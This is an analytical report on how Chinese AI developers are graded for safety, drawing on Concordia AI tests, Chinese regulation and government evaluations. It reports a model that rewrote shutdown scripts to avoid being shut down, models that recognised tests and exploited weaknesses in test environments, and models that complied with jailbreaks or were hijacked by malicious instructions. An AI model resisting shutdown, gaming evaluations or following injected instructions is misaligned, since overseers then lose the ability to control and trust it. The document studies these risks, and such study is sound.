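Research on reducing reward hacking would count under the technical safety research indicator in Existential Safety. If DeepSeek published enough of it to go from an F to an A on that indicator, and reviewers weighted the domain's four indicators equally, its overall score would rise by about 0.17 (4 ÷ 4 ÷ 6), from 0.47 to 0.64, which is still an F. For Z.ai, going from an F to an A on external testing would raise the overall score by about 0.11 to 0.99, just short of a D.

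## How Concordia AI scores models and describes companies

Concordia AI tests individual models and publishes their scores on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, whereas the Future of Life Institute grades companies. Concordia also works with two of the three companies. In November 2026, it published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, which DeepSeek commissioned and paid for, and guidelines on managing the risks of open models, which it wrote with Z.ai.

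### What the platform tests

The platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Concordia built the platform because developers' own assessments follow no common standard and lack independent checks, and one-off tests by outsiders don't track changes over time.

The report covered four areas of risk. Three of them, cyber offence, biological risk and chemical risk, concern people misusing a model. The fourth, loss of control, concerns what the model might do by itself, such as deceiving the people who run it. Concordia gives each model a capability score and a safety score, then combines them into a risk index. A high capability score is a warning, since it means the model is good at something dangerous.

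The table shows some of the benchmarks, or standard tests, that Concordia used in the first report.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Result in the 2025 Q3 report |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge about cyberattacks | Best score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year |
| CyberSecEval2-VulnerabilityExploit | Exploiting software flaws | Best score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 |
| CyBench | Hacking puzzles | Best score rose from 25.0 to 40.0 |
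| BioLP-Bench | Troubleshooting laboratory protocols | Four models beat human experts |
| LAB-Bench-SeqQA | Understanding DNA and protein sequences | Best model scored 71.5, against 79 for humans |
| SciKnowEval | Refusing harmful biological requests | 40% of models refused more than 80% |
| SOSBench-Bio | Refusing harmful biological requests | 15% of models refused more than 80% |
| SOSBench-Chem | Refusing harmful chemical requests | 30% of models refused more than 80% |
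| StrongReject | Resisting 31 jailbreak methods | 40% of models scored above 80 |
| MASK | Honesty | Four models scored above 80, and 30% scored below 50 |

Safety scores depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. SciKnowEval and SOSBench-Bio both test whether models refuse harmful biological requests, but far more models passed 80% on SciKnowEval, so a model's biology safety score could change with the weight given to each test. The cyber benchmarks have a similar problem. The best score was 88.0 for knowledge about attacks but only 40.0 on hacking puzzles, which are closer to what an attacker would need.

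MASK is a less direct measure than the refusal tests. Concordia treats dishonesty as an early warning for loss of control because a dishonest model may mislead people about its abilities or actions. This is plausible, but an honest model could still cause harm while accurately reporting its actions.

### How a safer model can show more risk

A simple formula shows how an index that combines capability and safety can behave. It is an illustration, not Concordia's own formula. Suppose both scores run from 0 to 100 and

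risk = capability × (100 − safety) ÷ 100

A weak model with a capability score of 20 and a safety score of 30 would have a risk of 14, while a strong model with scores of 85 and 80 would have a risk of 17. The strong model's safeguards fail less often, but when they do, the model gives an attacker much more help. It would need a safety score of about 83.5 to match the weak model's risk.

The risk index is a reasonable way to find the models that could do the most harm. It is a poor way to rank developers by how careful they are, because a company can get a low risk index simply by falling behind technically. The safety score is a better guide to how careful a developer is, although it still measures results rather than effort.

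A highly capable model can also get a low risk index if its safeguards are strong enough to offset its abilities. In the 2025 report, OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low indices in all four areas, even though they had some of the best results on the biology benchmarks.

Under the same formula, a model's risk score depends heavily on the kind of attack used in testing. When Concordia tested DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 with jailbreaks that adapted to the model, its safety performance fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area of risk. If the model had a capability score of 50 and a safety score of 80 before the attacks (both numbers are invented), its risk score would rise from 10 to 30 after a 40-point fall, or to 42.5 after a 65-point fall. On these assumptions, a test that used only ordinary harmful requests would understate the risk from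 a determined attacker by a factor of three or four.

Concordia also identifies models on what it calls the Risk Pareto Frontier. A model is on this frontier if no other model is both more capable and less safe. In 2025, most models on the frontier were reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Reasoning models scored far higher than other models on capability but about the same on safety.

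A model can leave the frontier without becoming any safer. For example, a DeepSeek model drops off if another developer releases a model that is more capable and has weaker safeguards, but anyone who has downloaded the DeepSeek model can still do everything with it that they could do before.

Ranking developers by their riskiest model would also be unfair to Alibaba, which maintains more models than DeepSeek or Z.ai. If Concordia tested ten Qwen models and two from DeepSeek, Alibaba would have more chances to produce an unusually bad result. Comparing flagship models released at about the same time would be fairer, but it would miss the smaller models that many people use.

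### Results since 2025

In the year before the first report, the highest risk index for any model rose by 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biological risk, 17% for chemical risk and 50% for loss of control. These are increases in running maximums, which can't fall even if every new model is safer than the last. A running maximum suits open models because people can keep using old versions, but it overstates the current danger from a closed model that its developer has withdrawn.

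The DeepSeek and Qwen families' risk indices for cyber offence, biology and chemistry rose sharply at first and then declined. Better safeguards are the most likely explanation, since new flagship models are rarely less capable than the ones they replace. Anyone who has kept a copy of the weights can still use the riskier earlier models. Concordia didn't single out Z.ai's GLM family in its main findings.

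In the 2025 report, open and closed models had similar capability and safety scores, apart from the most capable models, which were mostly closed. Open models scored notably lower on biology, but the overall results don't support the idea that they are generally worse protected.

When Concordia AI released its first-quarter report in May 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving but loss-of-control safety was stagnating. One possible reason is that it is fairly straightforward to train a model to refuse questions about weapons, whereas honesty and acceptance of shutdown are harder to specify and test. The trend is for the models as a group, so Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba may not all have improved.

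Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform in July 2026. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. A rise of that size needs explaining because none of the running maximums had risen by more than 50% in the year before the first report.

More capable models alone probably can't explain the increase. The best scores on the three cyber benchmarks in the table average about 73, so perfect scores would raise that average by only 37%. If the index is roughly proportional to capability, a severalfold rise on the same tests would also require much weaker safeguards, but Concordia reported in May that misuse safeguards were improving. Different tests or a new scale in version 2.0 therefore probably account for part of the increase. A Qwen score from 2025 is comparable with one from late 2026 only if Concordia calculated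 both in the same way.

### The test that DeepSeek commissioned

Concordia compared V4 Pro 0813 with its predecessor, V4 Pro 0424, and with three models from other developers: Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. It didn't include a Qwen model. It tested the four areas from the platform's first report and added harmful manipulation. In all five areas, V4 Pro 0813 had weaker dangerous capabilities than the best closed model and the best open one.

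The main misuse concerns were cyberattacks and biology. The model could help someone find and exploit vulnerabilities but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It scored above human baselines on some biological benchmarks and might help users troubleshoot laboratory work or interpret DNA and protein sequences. It had extensive chemistry knowledge but didn't lead the group in advanced reasoning or knowledge of hazardous compounds.

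Its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot than its predecessor's. It also avoided persuading people on harmful topics much more often than its predecessor did, but still clearly less often than the other models. In the loss-of-control tests, it showed limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods.

The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Guardrails here are protections added around the model, such as those on an API, the interface through which customers use a model running on someone else's servers. The guardrails also improved the model's resistance to attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest improvement in biology.

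V4 Pro 0813 was at least as safe as comparable open models when it had guardrails, but it broke safety rules much more often without them. A company that downloads the weights has to supply its own guardrails, so a good score for DeepSeek's model behind a guarded API may not apply to a copy running on the company's own servers. Buyers should therefore ask which set-up a score describes.

Concordia AI says that it designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results itself, that DeepSeek didn't review, revise or veto the findings, and that the two agreed in advance on a payment that didn't depend on the outcome. The unflattering shutdown result gives that account some support. The contract would show whether DeepSeek had the right to veto the report, even if it didn't use it. Even with a fee fixed in advance, a testing firm may want repeat business. The Index's survey covers this kind of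 commercial dependence.

Three of the five people who wrote the DeepSeek assessment, Brian Tse, Weibing Wang and Yuan Cheng, also worked with Z.ai's staff on the guidelines for open models, so they were comparing a client's model with one from a company they had collaborated with. There is no sign that this affected the results. Readers could check by comparing the commissioned results with the platform's scores for the same models, or by repeating some of the tests on the open weights.

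The assessment could help DeepSeek in the Index's Risk Assessment domain, but even a full extra point there would leave its overall grade at an F. The assessment may also have come too late. Concordia published it on 26 November 2026, and the institute stopped collecting evidence for the previous year's winter edition on 8 November.

If 0813 refers to 13 August, as the name suggests, the results also came out more than three months after that version. They may help people decide how to use the model, but they would be much weaker evidence that DeepSeek had checked it for danger before releasing it.

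### Where the tests can mislead

Many benchmarks are public, so their questions can end up in a model's training data, whether or not the developer intends it. On the risk index, a model that has seen the questions in a capability test looks more dangerous than it is, while one that has practised on a refusal test looks safer than it is. Concordia checked for this contamination in the DeepSeek assessment. Such checks can find test questions that a model has memorised, but they are less likely to detect training on close imitations.

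Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Concordia found that V4 Pro 0813 often did so on two loss-of-control benchmarks, Agentic-Misalignment and Shutdown-Resistance, and advises caution with those results. This could bias the 40% figure for shutdown scripts in either direction. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, which would make the figure too low. It might also treat the scenario as a game and rewrite a script that it would leave alone in real use, which would make the figure too high.

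The model sometimes tried to get around a task by searching for the answer or exploiting weaknesses in the testing environment. A model that finds an answer online can score well without having the skill the test is meant to measure. Concordia looked through the logs for such cases and found few actual shortcuts, though it still considers the tendency worth watching. It also checked for refusals during capability tests, because a model that refuses may look less capable than it is.

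Testing through an API has a more basic limit for open models. Concordia compared the model with and without guardrails, which partly shows what a downloader would get. But it used black-box tests, in which the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs, so it couldn't show what happens after someone retrains the model to remove its safeguards.

Concordia's own guidance, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), warns that a single copy with its safeguards removed can reach many users. It also notes that open weights allow more realistic attack tests than black-box probing does. Because DeepSeek released its weights, Concordia could have retrained a copy and measured how quickly the safeguards disappeared. Adding that test would make the next assessment much more useful for judging the open version.

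Retraining a model on common, harmless data can weaken its safeguards, according to Tse and colleagues. A hospital that adapts an open model to medical records, for example, may end up with a less safe model than the one Concordia scored. The hospital would need to repeat the tests on its own version.

### Red lines, yellow lines and Z.ai's part in them

A risk index compares how dangerous models look, but a developer also has to decide when a model is too dangerous to release. Concordia and Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, now in version 2.0, to guide such decisions. Its six stages are identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing the risks, evaluating them, reducing them and governing the whole process.

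The framework's red lines mark unacceptable outcomes, and its yellow lines are early warnings that a developer should strengthen its safety and security measures. Both cover cyber offence, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Researchers who applied an earlier version to recent frontier models placed all of them in the green or yellow zone, so none had crossed a red line. A model can therefore have a higher risk index than all its rivals without reaching the point at which the framework calls for suspending development or release.

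The framework may come to influence Chinese standards. *AI Safety in China #26*, an issue of Concordia's newsletter, covers the AI safety working group that TC260, China's main standards body in the field, set up in March 2026. At the group's first meeting, its chair, Shanghai AI Laboratory director Zhou Bowen, called for it to anticipate frontier risks.

Many of the framework's measures rely on controls that a developer gives up in an open release, so Concordia and Z.ai wrote a companion framework to adapt those measures. They ask developers to consider where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how well society could cope with the harm.

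Tse and colleagues conclude that developers of open models should set their warning levels more conservatively. To use invented numbers, suppose a developer is willing to release a closed model that can complete half of a set of hacking tasks, because it can monitor users and block suspicious accounts. It might have to act when an open model can complete a quarter of them. The extra margin makes up for losing those controls and being unable to take the weights back.

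The framework covers only open models that approach or match the frontier in areas relevant to serious risks. Running and retraining the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk from these models to come mainly from well-resourced attackers. They also describe the benefits of openness, including independent checks on developers' claims and defenders' ability to run models on their own systems.

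They leave loss of control out of their list of risks that open release makes worse, citing a lack of substantial evidence, and say they will add it if such evidence appears. Concordia's DeepSeek assessment may be a first piece of that evidence. V4 Pro 0813 interfered with shutdown scripts more than three times as often without guardrails, and an open release lets people run it without them. The model often recognised such tests, so the result is far from conclusive, but it is a reason to reconsider the omission.

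The Future of Life Institute has been urging Z.ai to publish a safety framework. Three Z.ai employees contributed to this document, which covers much of what a company framework should, but it offers guidance to the whole open-model community. A framework for Z.ai itself would also need to commit the company to particular tests for its GLM models and specify what it would do if a model exceeded the limits.

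Reviewers might still give partial credit. If the document raised Z.ai's average in the Safety Frameworks domain by one point, the company's overall score would rise from 0.88 to 1.05, a D. The next GLM release would provide better evidence of whether Z.ai follows its own advice. Outsiders could look for test results that Z.ai published before releasing the weights, the warning levels it had set, and an explanation of its decision.

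### How Concordia describes companies

Concordia's written reports serve a different purpose from its scores. Its *State of AI Safety in China* series covers companies, research and policy across the country. Concordia released the 2026 edition on 14 July, along with an interactive website. An earlier edition, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), opens with findings on research and diplomacy. Chinese researchers had published nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months, and 11 research groups accounted for a substantial share of them.

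Such figures help in judging whether a country has people working on the problem, but are much less useful for judging a particular developer. A university group could publish ten papers on removing dangerous knowledge from models without Alibaba using any of the methods in Qwen. To count this research in Alibaba's favour, a grader would need to find Alibaba employees among the authors or evidence that the company had adopted the work.

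The newsletter covers developers' practices case by case. In September and October 2026, it reported on Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3, DeepSeek's work on reward hacking, a new safety department at ByteDance, and Moonshot's efforts to limit the use of Kimi for cyberattacks. A grader could use these reports to find company documents, particularly Chinese-language ones that the Index's staff might miss. But editors choose what is newsworthy, so a company left out of the newsletter hasn't necessarily done less on safety.

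Anyone describing Chinese developers' safety work also has little published material to use. SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the firm could match published safety results to only 31 models, nine of which had results available by launch.

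SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases, although it acknowledged that companies could have run tests privately. The percentages count a minor variant the same as a new flagship, so a company that releases many small versions can look worse than one with a few large models. But SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. Concordia's DeepSeek assessment covers all three, but it came out after the period SemiAnalysis reviewed.

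## Whether the same indicators suit Chinese and American companies

Chinese developers answer to regulators through filings and security assessments that outsiders don't see, whereas American developers publish voluntary promises. An index built on public documents can therefore credit an American company for a promise it is free to drop, and give a Chinese company no credit for an assessment it had to complete before launch. On this view, part of the gap between Anthropic's C+ and Z.ai's D- reflects how much of each company's paperwork is public.

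Events in 2026 strengthened this objection. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain limits. A Chinese company can't revise a legal duty in that way. The institute also tells its reviewers that a fair comparison is hard, because it isn't clear whether companies are more likely to keep their own promises or to follow draft laws and standards that aren't yet in force.

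Still, the unseen paperwork would justify higher grades only if it covered the severe risks that the Index mainly focuses on. Whether it does depends on what Chinese regulators ask for.

### What regulators require before release

National rules, including the 2023 interim measures on generative AI services, require Chinese developers to file their algorithms with the authorities, carry out a security assessment before deployment, label AI-generated content, record where their training data came from and make their models refuse certain requests. The Future of Life Institute lists fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. Regulators can also suspend a service or revoke a licence.

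The standard GB/T 45654-2025 sets out the method for the security assessment. "GB/T" marks a recommended national standard, so a company faces no penalty for departing from the standard itself. But regulators refer to it when they judge whether a company has met the binding rules, which makes it close to compulsory in practice. If Alibaba wanted to launch a new Qwen chatbot in China, for example, it would normally assess the chatbot by this method. If the regulator found the assessment inadequate, it would penalise Alibaba for breaching the interim measures.

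Local rules add few requirements for these three companies. Most of the rules promote the industry, and a company that ignores them mainly risks losing subsidies or access to computing power. Shenzhen requires advance assessment of high-risk AI applications but doesn't specify which risks to assess. Its regulation also doesn't apply to models from Beijing or from Zhejiang province, where both DeepSeek and Alibaba develop theirs.

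The interim measures govern services. It is less clear what they require of a company that posts a model's weights for anyone to download. Many people outside China get DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen models this way.

### What the rules leave out

As of June 2026, the Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule or recommended national standard that explicitly addresses frontier AI risks or sets out how to assess them. A developer can therefore complete every compulsory step without testing whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon.

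This weakens the objection considerably. The files outsiders can't see probably contain a good deal about unlawful content, data and labelling. They may also include evidence that a model refuses some dangerous requests. But a refusal test doesn't show what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards, and the rules give a company no particular reason to find out.

A draft standard from Shanghai comes closer, naming several high-risk capabilities, including writing malware, enabling chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people and self-replicating. However, it would require evaluation only for cyber risks, such as phishing, password cracking and exploiting software flaws. Companies also don't have to follow it, because it is a draft.

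California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results, before or at the same time as they release a new frontier model. They must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. American companies, like Chinese ones, are therefore now bound by law and not only by their own promises. The difference is that the American legal duties produce documents that the Index can grade.

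### Version 3.0 of the national framework

China's main national document on severe AI risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework, from the standards committee TC260. Version 2.0 came out in September 2025, and the Index's reviewers had a summary of it. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern in that version about the abuse of open models and about loss of control. Version 2.0 also called for regular testing for loss of control and for attention to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons.

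TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, more than three months after the Index's evidence date. It drafted the document under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) covers the risk that models acquire permissions without authorisation, deceive evaluators or hide their real abilities. The committee cites industry reports of models that rewrote or disabled shutdown scripts. Concordia later saw DeepSeek's V4 Pro 0813 do the same in some tests. TC260 also warns that people can remove or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that the developer can't then repair every copy. It criticises closed models too, because outsiders find it hard to audit their safety rules.

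None of this creates a legal duty to test. In ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson said the new version sets out recommendations. The committee's stated aims include research towards agreed norms for catastrophic risks, which suggests that none exist yet.

The TC260 framework also sorts risks differently from the safety frameworks that score well on the Index. Those frameworks tend to set thresholds for what a model can do, while TC260 grades risk by where people use the AI, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. There are five risk levels, according to a commentary by 민. A company could follow this scheme carefully and still have no rule about which test result would stop a release.

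"Safety" also has a broader meaning in China. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and TC260 counts foreign export controls that cut off chips and software as a safety risk. Its framework also lists information bubbles and damage to cultural diversity. Work on these problems would earn a developer little or nothing in the Index.

Rules may become binding first for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for their safety, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In May, three government bodies issued a policy that lists "operational loss of control" as a risk, and they told developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents. The Standard calls this document both a policy and a set of rules. If it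 is binding, the institute's June finding needs a qualification for agents, though a duty to get better at blocking bad behaviour is much vaguer than a duty to run a specified test.

### The Chinese AI Safety Commitments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed the voluntary AI Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺). *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares these with the commitments a mostly Western group of companies made in Seoul in May 2024, and finds similar and sometimes identical language.

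The signatories promised to attack their own models to find severe threats (red-teaming), to be open about their models' abilities and limitations, and to build internal structures for safety. The Chinese text goes further than the Seoul one on protecting data and critical infrastructure, and it has a specific line on safety measures for open-source projects. It mainly lacks the core of the Seoul commitments, under which each company sets limits for dangerous capabilities and decides in advance what it will do if a model crosses them. Singer suggests that these red lines may have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it welcomed AI.

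Z.ai appears to have signed both sets of commitments. Under its earlier name, Zhipu, it was the only Chinese company to sign at the Seoul summit. Singer counts 16 of the 17 Chinese signatories to the other set as new to such commitments. Grading Alibaba would require checking whether it is on the list of signatories.

The Chinese commitments have some official backing. The industry alliance behind them takes guidance from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and a think tank under the ministry announced them. Working groups from the same alliance made recommendations in 2019 and 2020 that later informed Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signed in 2024 may have expected regulation to follow.

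Public checks on whether the signatories have kept their commitments are hard to find. The Index offers a partial one for DeepSeek. The company promised to be open with both the public and the government about its models' abilities and limits, but the institute's staff found no mention of dangerous-capability evaluations for V4. Even if DeepSeek showed officials some results, publishing nothing on the subject is hard to reconcile with that promise.

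The Index has an indicator for the Seoul commitments but none for the Chinese ones, which looks like an oversight. If the institute fixed this by adding an eleventh indicator to Information Sharing, even an A on it would raise DeepSeek's overall score only slightly, by about 0.05 at most, assuming equal weights.

### The indicators that fit Chinese companies worst

Four of the ten indicators in Information Sharing are especially open to the charge of unfairness.

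- **G7 reporting.** Companies get credit for submitting detailed safety disclosures to the Hiroshima AI Process. The G7 set this up, and China isn't a member.
- **The EU code of practice.** Companies sign this to show that they comply with European rules on general-purpose AI. A developer with little business in Europe has less reason to bother.
- **The institute's own survey.** Z.ai answered it, so being Chinese doesn't prevent a company from taking part. Two Western companies, xAI and Mistral, didn't answer.
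- **The superintelligence statement.** Endorsing it means calling for a ban on work that several frontier developers openly pursue. It is probably at least as awkward for OpenAI as for Alibaba.

The policy engagement indicator covers public statements, testimony and membership of regulatory coalitions, which are normal ways of influencing American law. Chinese companies often work through standards committees instead. According to 민, 26 research bodies, universities and companies helped to write version 3.0 of the national framework. A grader could look for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba in its acknowledgements section.

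Other indicators in the domain don't depend on a company's nationality. Any company can publish its system prompt (the standing instructions it gives a model) or a specification of how the model should behave. None of the three Chinese developers publishes either, and neither do Google DeepMind or Meta. xAI, an American company, got the same D for Information Sharing as Z.ai and Alibaba.

### Testing the objection with numbers

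Removing the whole Information Sharing domain hurts the Chinese companies' scores because it is one of their better domains, so these indicators do not seem to be lowering their results. The table shows this adjustment and two others. The scores are ranges because the institute publishes only letter grades for each domain.

| Company | Published score | Without Information Sharing | With a B in Information Sharing | Without the indicators that fit worst |
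|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | 0.80 to 0.86 (D-) | 1.16 to 1.21 (D) | 0.95 to 0.97 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | 0.78 to 0.84 (D-) | 1.15 to 1.20 (D) | 0.98 to 1.01 (D- or D) |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | 0.36 to 0.42 (F) | 0.80 to 0.85 (D-) | 0.55 to 0.58 (F) |

Dropping the domain would also lower the scores of the leading American companies, which do very well in it. Anthropic's lead over Z.ai would shrink from 1.78 points to between 1.60 and 1.74, so the domain accounts for only a small part of the gap.

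A B in Information Sharing would put Z.ai slightly above OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which both got a B-. That would be a generous correction for any unfairness in this domain, but it would raise Z.ai's overall score only to about 1.2, still below Meta's 1.32.

The last column shows the domain score recalculated without the four indicators listed above, except that Z.ai's score still includes the survey, which the company answered. The calculation assumes that reviewers weighted the indicators equally and gave the companies no credit for the ones removed. On these assumptions, Alibaba could just reach a D, while the other two companies would keep their letter grades.

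### Where the objection could still be right

These calculations change only one of the six domains. But most of the other five also depend on published evidence, so they would not reflect work that a company had shown only to a regulator.

Unpublished work in those domains could affect a company's score far more than anything in Information Sharing. If Z.ai had unpublished evidence good enough for a C in each of the three domains it failed, its overall score would rise to between 1.57 and 1.72, a D+ or possibly a C-. Nobody outside the company and its regulators can rule this out. But since Chinese rules don't require tests for frontier risks, Z.ai would have had to do most of that work voluntarily and then decide not to publish it.

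The Current Harms grades give the best hint of how the companies would do if not disclosing information counted against them less, because much of the evidence comes from benchmarks that outsiders can run. Z.ai and Alibaba both got a C-, one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well above Meta and xAI, which gives the objection some support. Chinese rules on what models may say could partly explain these two grades, since they give developers a strong motive to train models to refuse. DeepSeek's grade, a D-, doesn't support the objection.

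### The graders' reply

The institute's main response was to brief its reviewers on Chinese law. The briefing explains how much force recommended standards, and even drafts, have in practice. It also suggests that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because their regulators expect different things. After reading this, the reviewers still concluded that the three companies' ratings largely reflected the regulatory environment rather than "independent safety leadership".

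If that is right, regulation has already raised the Chinese companies' grades. The reply answers well the charge that the reviewers didn't understand China, but it doesn't address the unseen filings. A reviewer can learn from a summary of the law what Alibaba had to do, but would need other evidence to judge how well Alibaba did it.

The objection accounts less well for differences among the Chinese companies. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba work under the same national rules, yet DeepSeek scored about 0.4 points lower than the other two. Mistral, a European company with European law and the EU code to follow, scored lower than all three.

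A model's near-term risks are the same whether its developer tested it voluntarily or because the law required it. Initiative matters more for risks that the law doesn't yet cover. For Chinese developers, those still include most frontier risks, so the reviewers were entitled to ask for more than compliance.

If scorecards give Chinese companies limited credit for security assessments because Chinese law requires them, they should also give American companies limited credit for transparency reports required by California law. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

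The institute could answer much of the objection by making a modest change to the Index and giving credit for a published summary of any regulator's assessment, whether the regulator is in Beijing, Brussels or Sacramento. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba could then earn credit for work they already have to do, and readers could see whether those assessments cover anything beyond content and data.

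## Comparing the grades with other assessments of the same companies

Readers can compare the Index's grades for Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek with assessments based on other evidence. The main ones come from a university team that scores companies for transparency, American and Chinese government testing bodies, and a startup that runs safety benchmarks. None of them published a ranking of all three companies. The American tests support the Index's placement of Z.ai above DeepSeek, but the transparency scores put DeepSeek above Alibaba, the reverse of their order in the July 2026 Index.

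### Transparency scores

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) works with researchers at other universities to produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gives a company one point for each of 100 pieces of information it discloses adequately. In the December 2025 edition, DeepSeek got 32 points and Alibaba 26, against an average of 41 for the 13 companies covered (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Z.ai has no score because it didn't respond when the team contacted it in 2025.

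Companies earn these points for disclosing information, whatever it reveals, so a company could report that its model had failed every safety test and still earn them. About 20 of the indicators in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) overlap with the AI Safety Index, such as those on risk thresholds, outside testing, rewards for reporting flaws and protection of whistleblowers. The others mostly concern topics such as training data, computing power, energy and customers. DeepSeek's six-point lead could therefore come entirely from describing how it trained R1, the model assessed, rather than from disclosures about severe risks. The team publishes a report on each company, so readers can add up the 20 or so relevant indicators separately.

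The six-point gap between DeepSeek and Alibaba is also small. Two members of the team scored every indicator independently and disagreed on 138 of 1,300 scores, or about 11 per company, before settling their differences by discussion. The team then showed all the companies their provisional results, and scores rose by an average of almost 10 points after the companies replied. A developer that responds to its provisional results can probably gain more than six points.

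Wan and colleagues also tested how much a careful search misses. For six companies that submitted no report, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, the researchers collected public documents themselves and had an AI agent do the same search. For Alibaba, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 16 indicators, and missed information that they had found on another 16. The team included a Chinese speaker, so language alone doesn't explain the gaps. The Future of Life Institute's staff face the same problem when they fill in their grading sheets, so "Not Mentioned" is weaker evidence for a company like Alibaba, with many products and scattered documents, than for a company with a single flagship model.

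### The American government's tests

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, published results from its own tests of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents based on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those based on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from a user's task.

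All three are now old. In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that its capabilities were about eight months behind the frontier. That estimate helps judge how much harm the model could do, but not how carefully DeepSeek tested it.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is the most useful American test for comparing Chinese developers. It covers capabilities, resistance to attack and safeguards, and compares GLM-5.2 with models including DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. None of the publicly available attacks that CAISI tried took control of an agent running on GLM-5.2. The model also withstood attacks that an automated system kept refining for longer than the other open models did, but not for as long as the closed American models.

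GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were uneven. CAISI tested its cyber safeguards with 30 plainly malicious requests, and the model refused most of them, with or without a jailbreak. But it refused none of ten longer tasks that involved developing working exploits without an openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones.

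GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 scored about the same on most of the general benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 scored higher on a set of hacking puzzles (39% against an estimated 32%), so lower ability alone doesn't explain why GLM-5.2 was safer.

The comparison with American models needs more caution. CAISI downloaded the Chinese models' weights and ran them without extra protection, but it tested the American models with all the safeguards of their public versions, including separate filters for dangerous subjects where the developer used them. Concordia's tests of a later DeepSeek model with and without guardrails suggest that this difference in set-up could account for a good part of the gap. It can't account for the difference between GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4, because CAISI ran both the same way.

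Alibaba is missing from these results. The 2025 evaluation covered only DeepSeek among Chinese developers, and the safeguard tests on GLM-5.2 included no Qwen model.

### The Chinese institute's tests

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, has tested models from the same three companies that the Index grades. In July 2025 it released results for 15 models used for coding: nine Qwen models from Alibaba, four GLM models from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. According to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of ChinAI, Jeff Ding's newsletter of translations from Chinese, CAICT rated one model as controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium and two as high.

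CAICT's ratings would be the best available check on the Index if it had named the models, but most of its published results are anonymous. Only four of the 15 models were rated controllable or low risk, so at least five of Alibaba's nine Qwen models must have been medium or high risk. The totals don't establish a similar minimum for the other two companies. DeepSeek's two models could have been among the four safest or could have been the two rated high risk, and Z.ai's four could all have been controllable or low risk.

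CAICT also runs a general safety benchmark. The first version, from April 2024, tested for a desire for power and for hostility to humanity, which are both close to what the Index calls existential safety. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* describes quarterly updates, such as one for late 2024 that covered 16 models, including one from DeepSeek. CAICT doesn't publicly attribute those scores to companies either.

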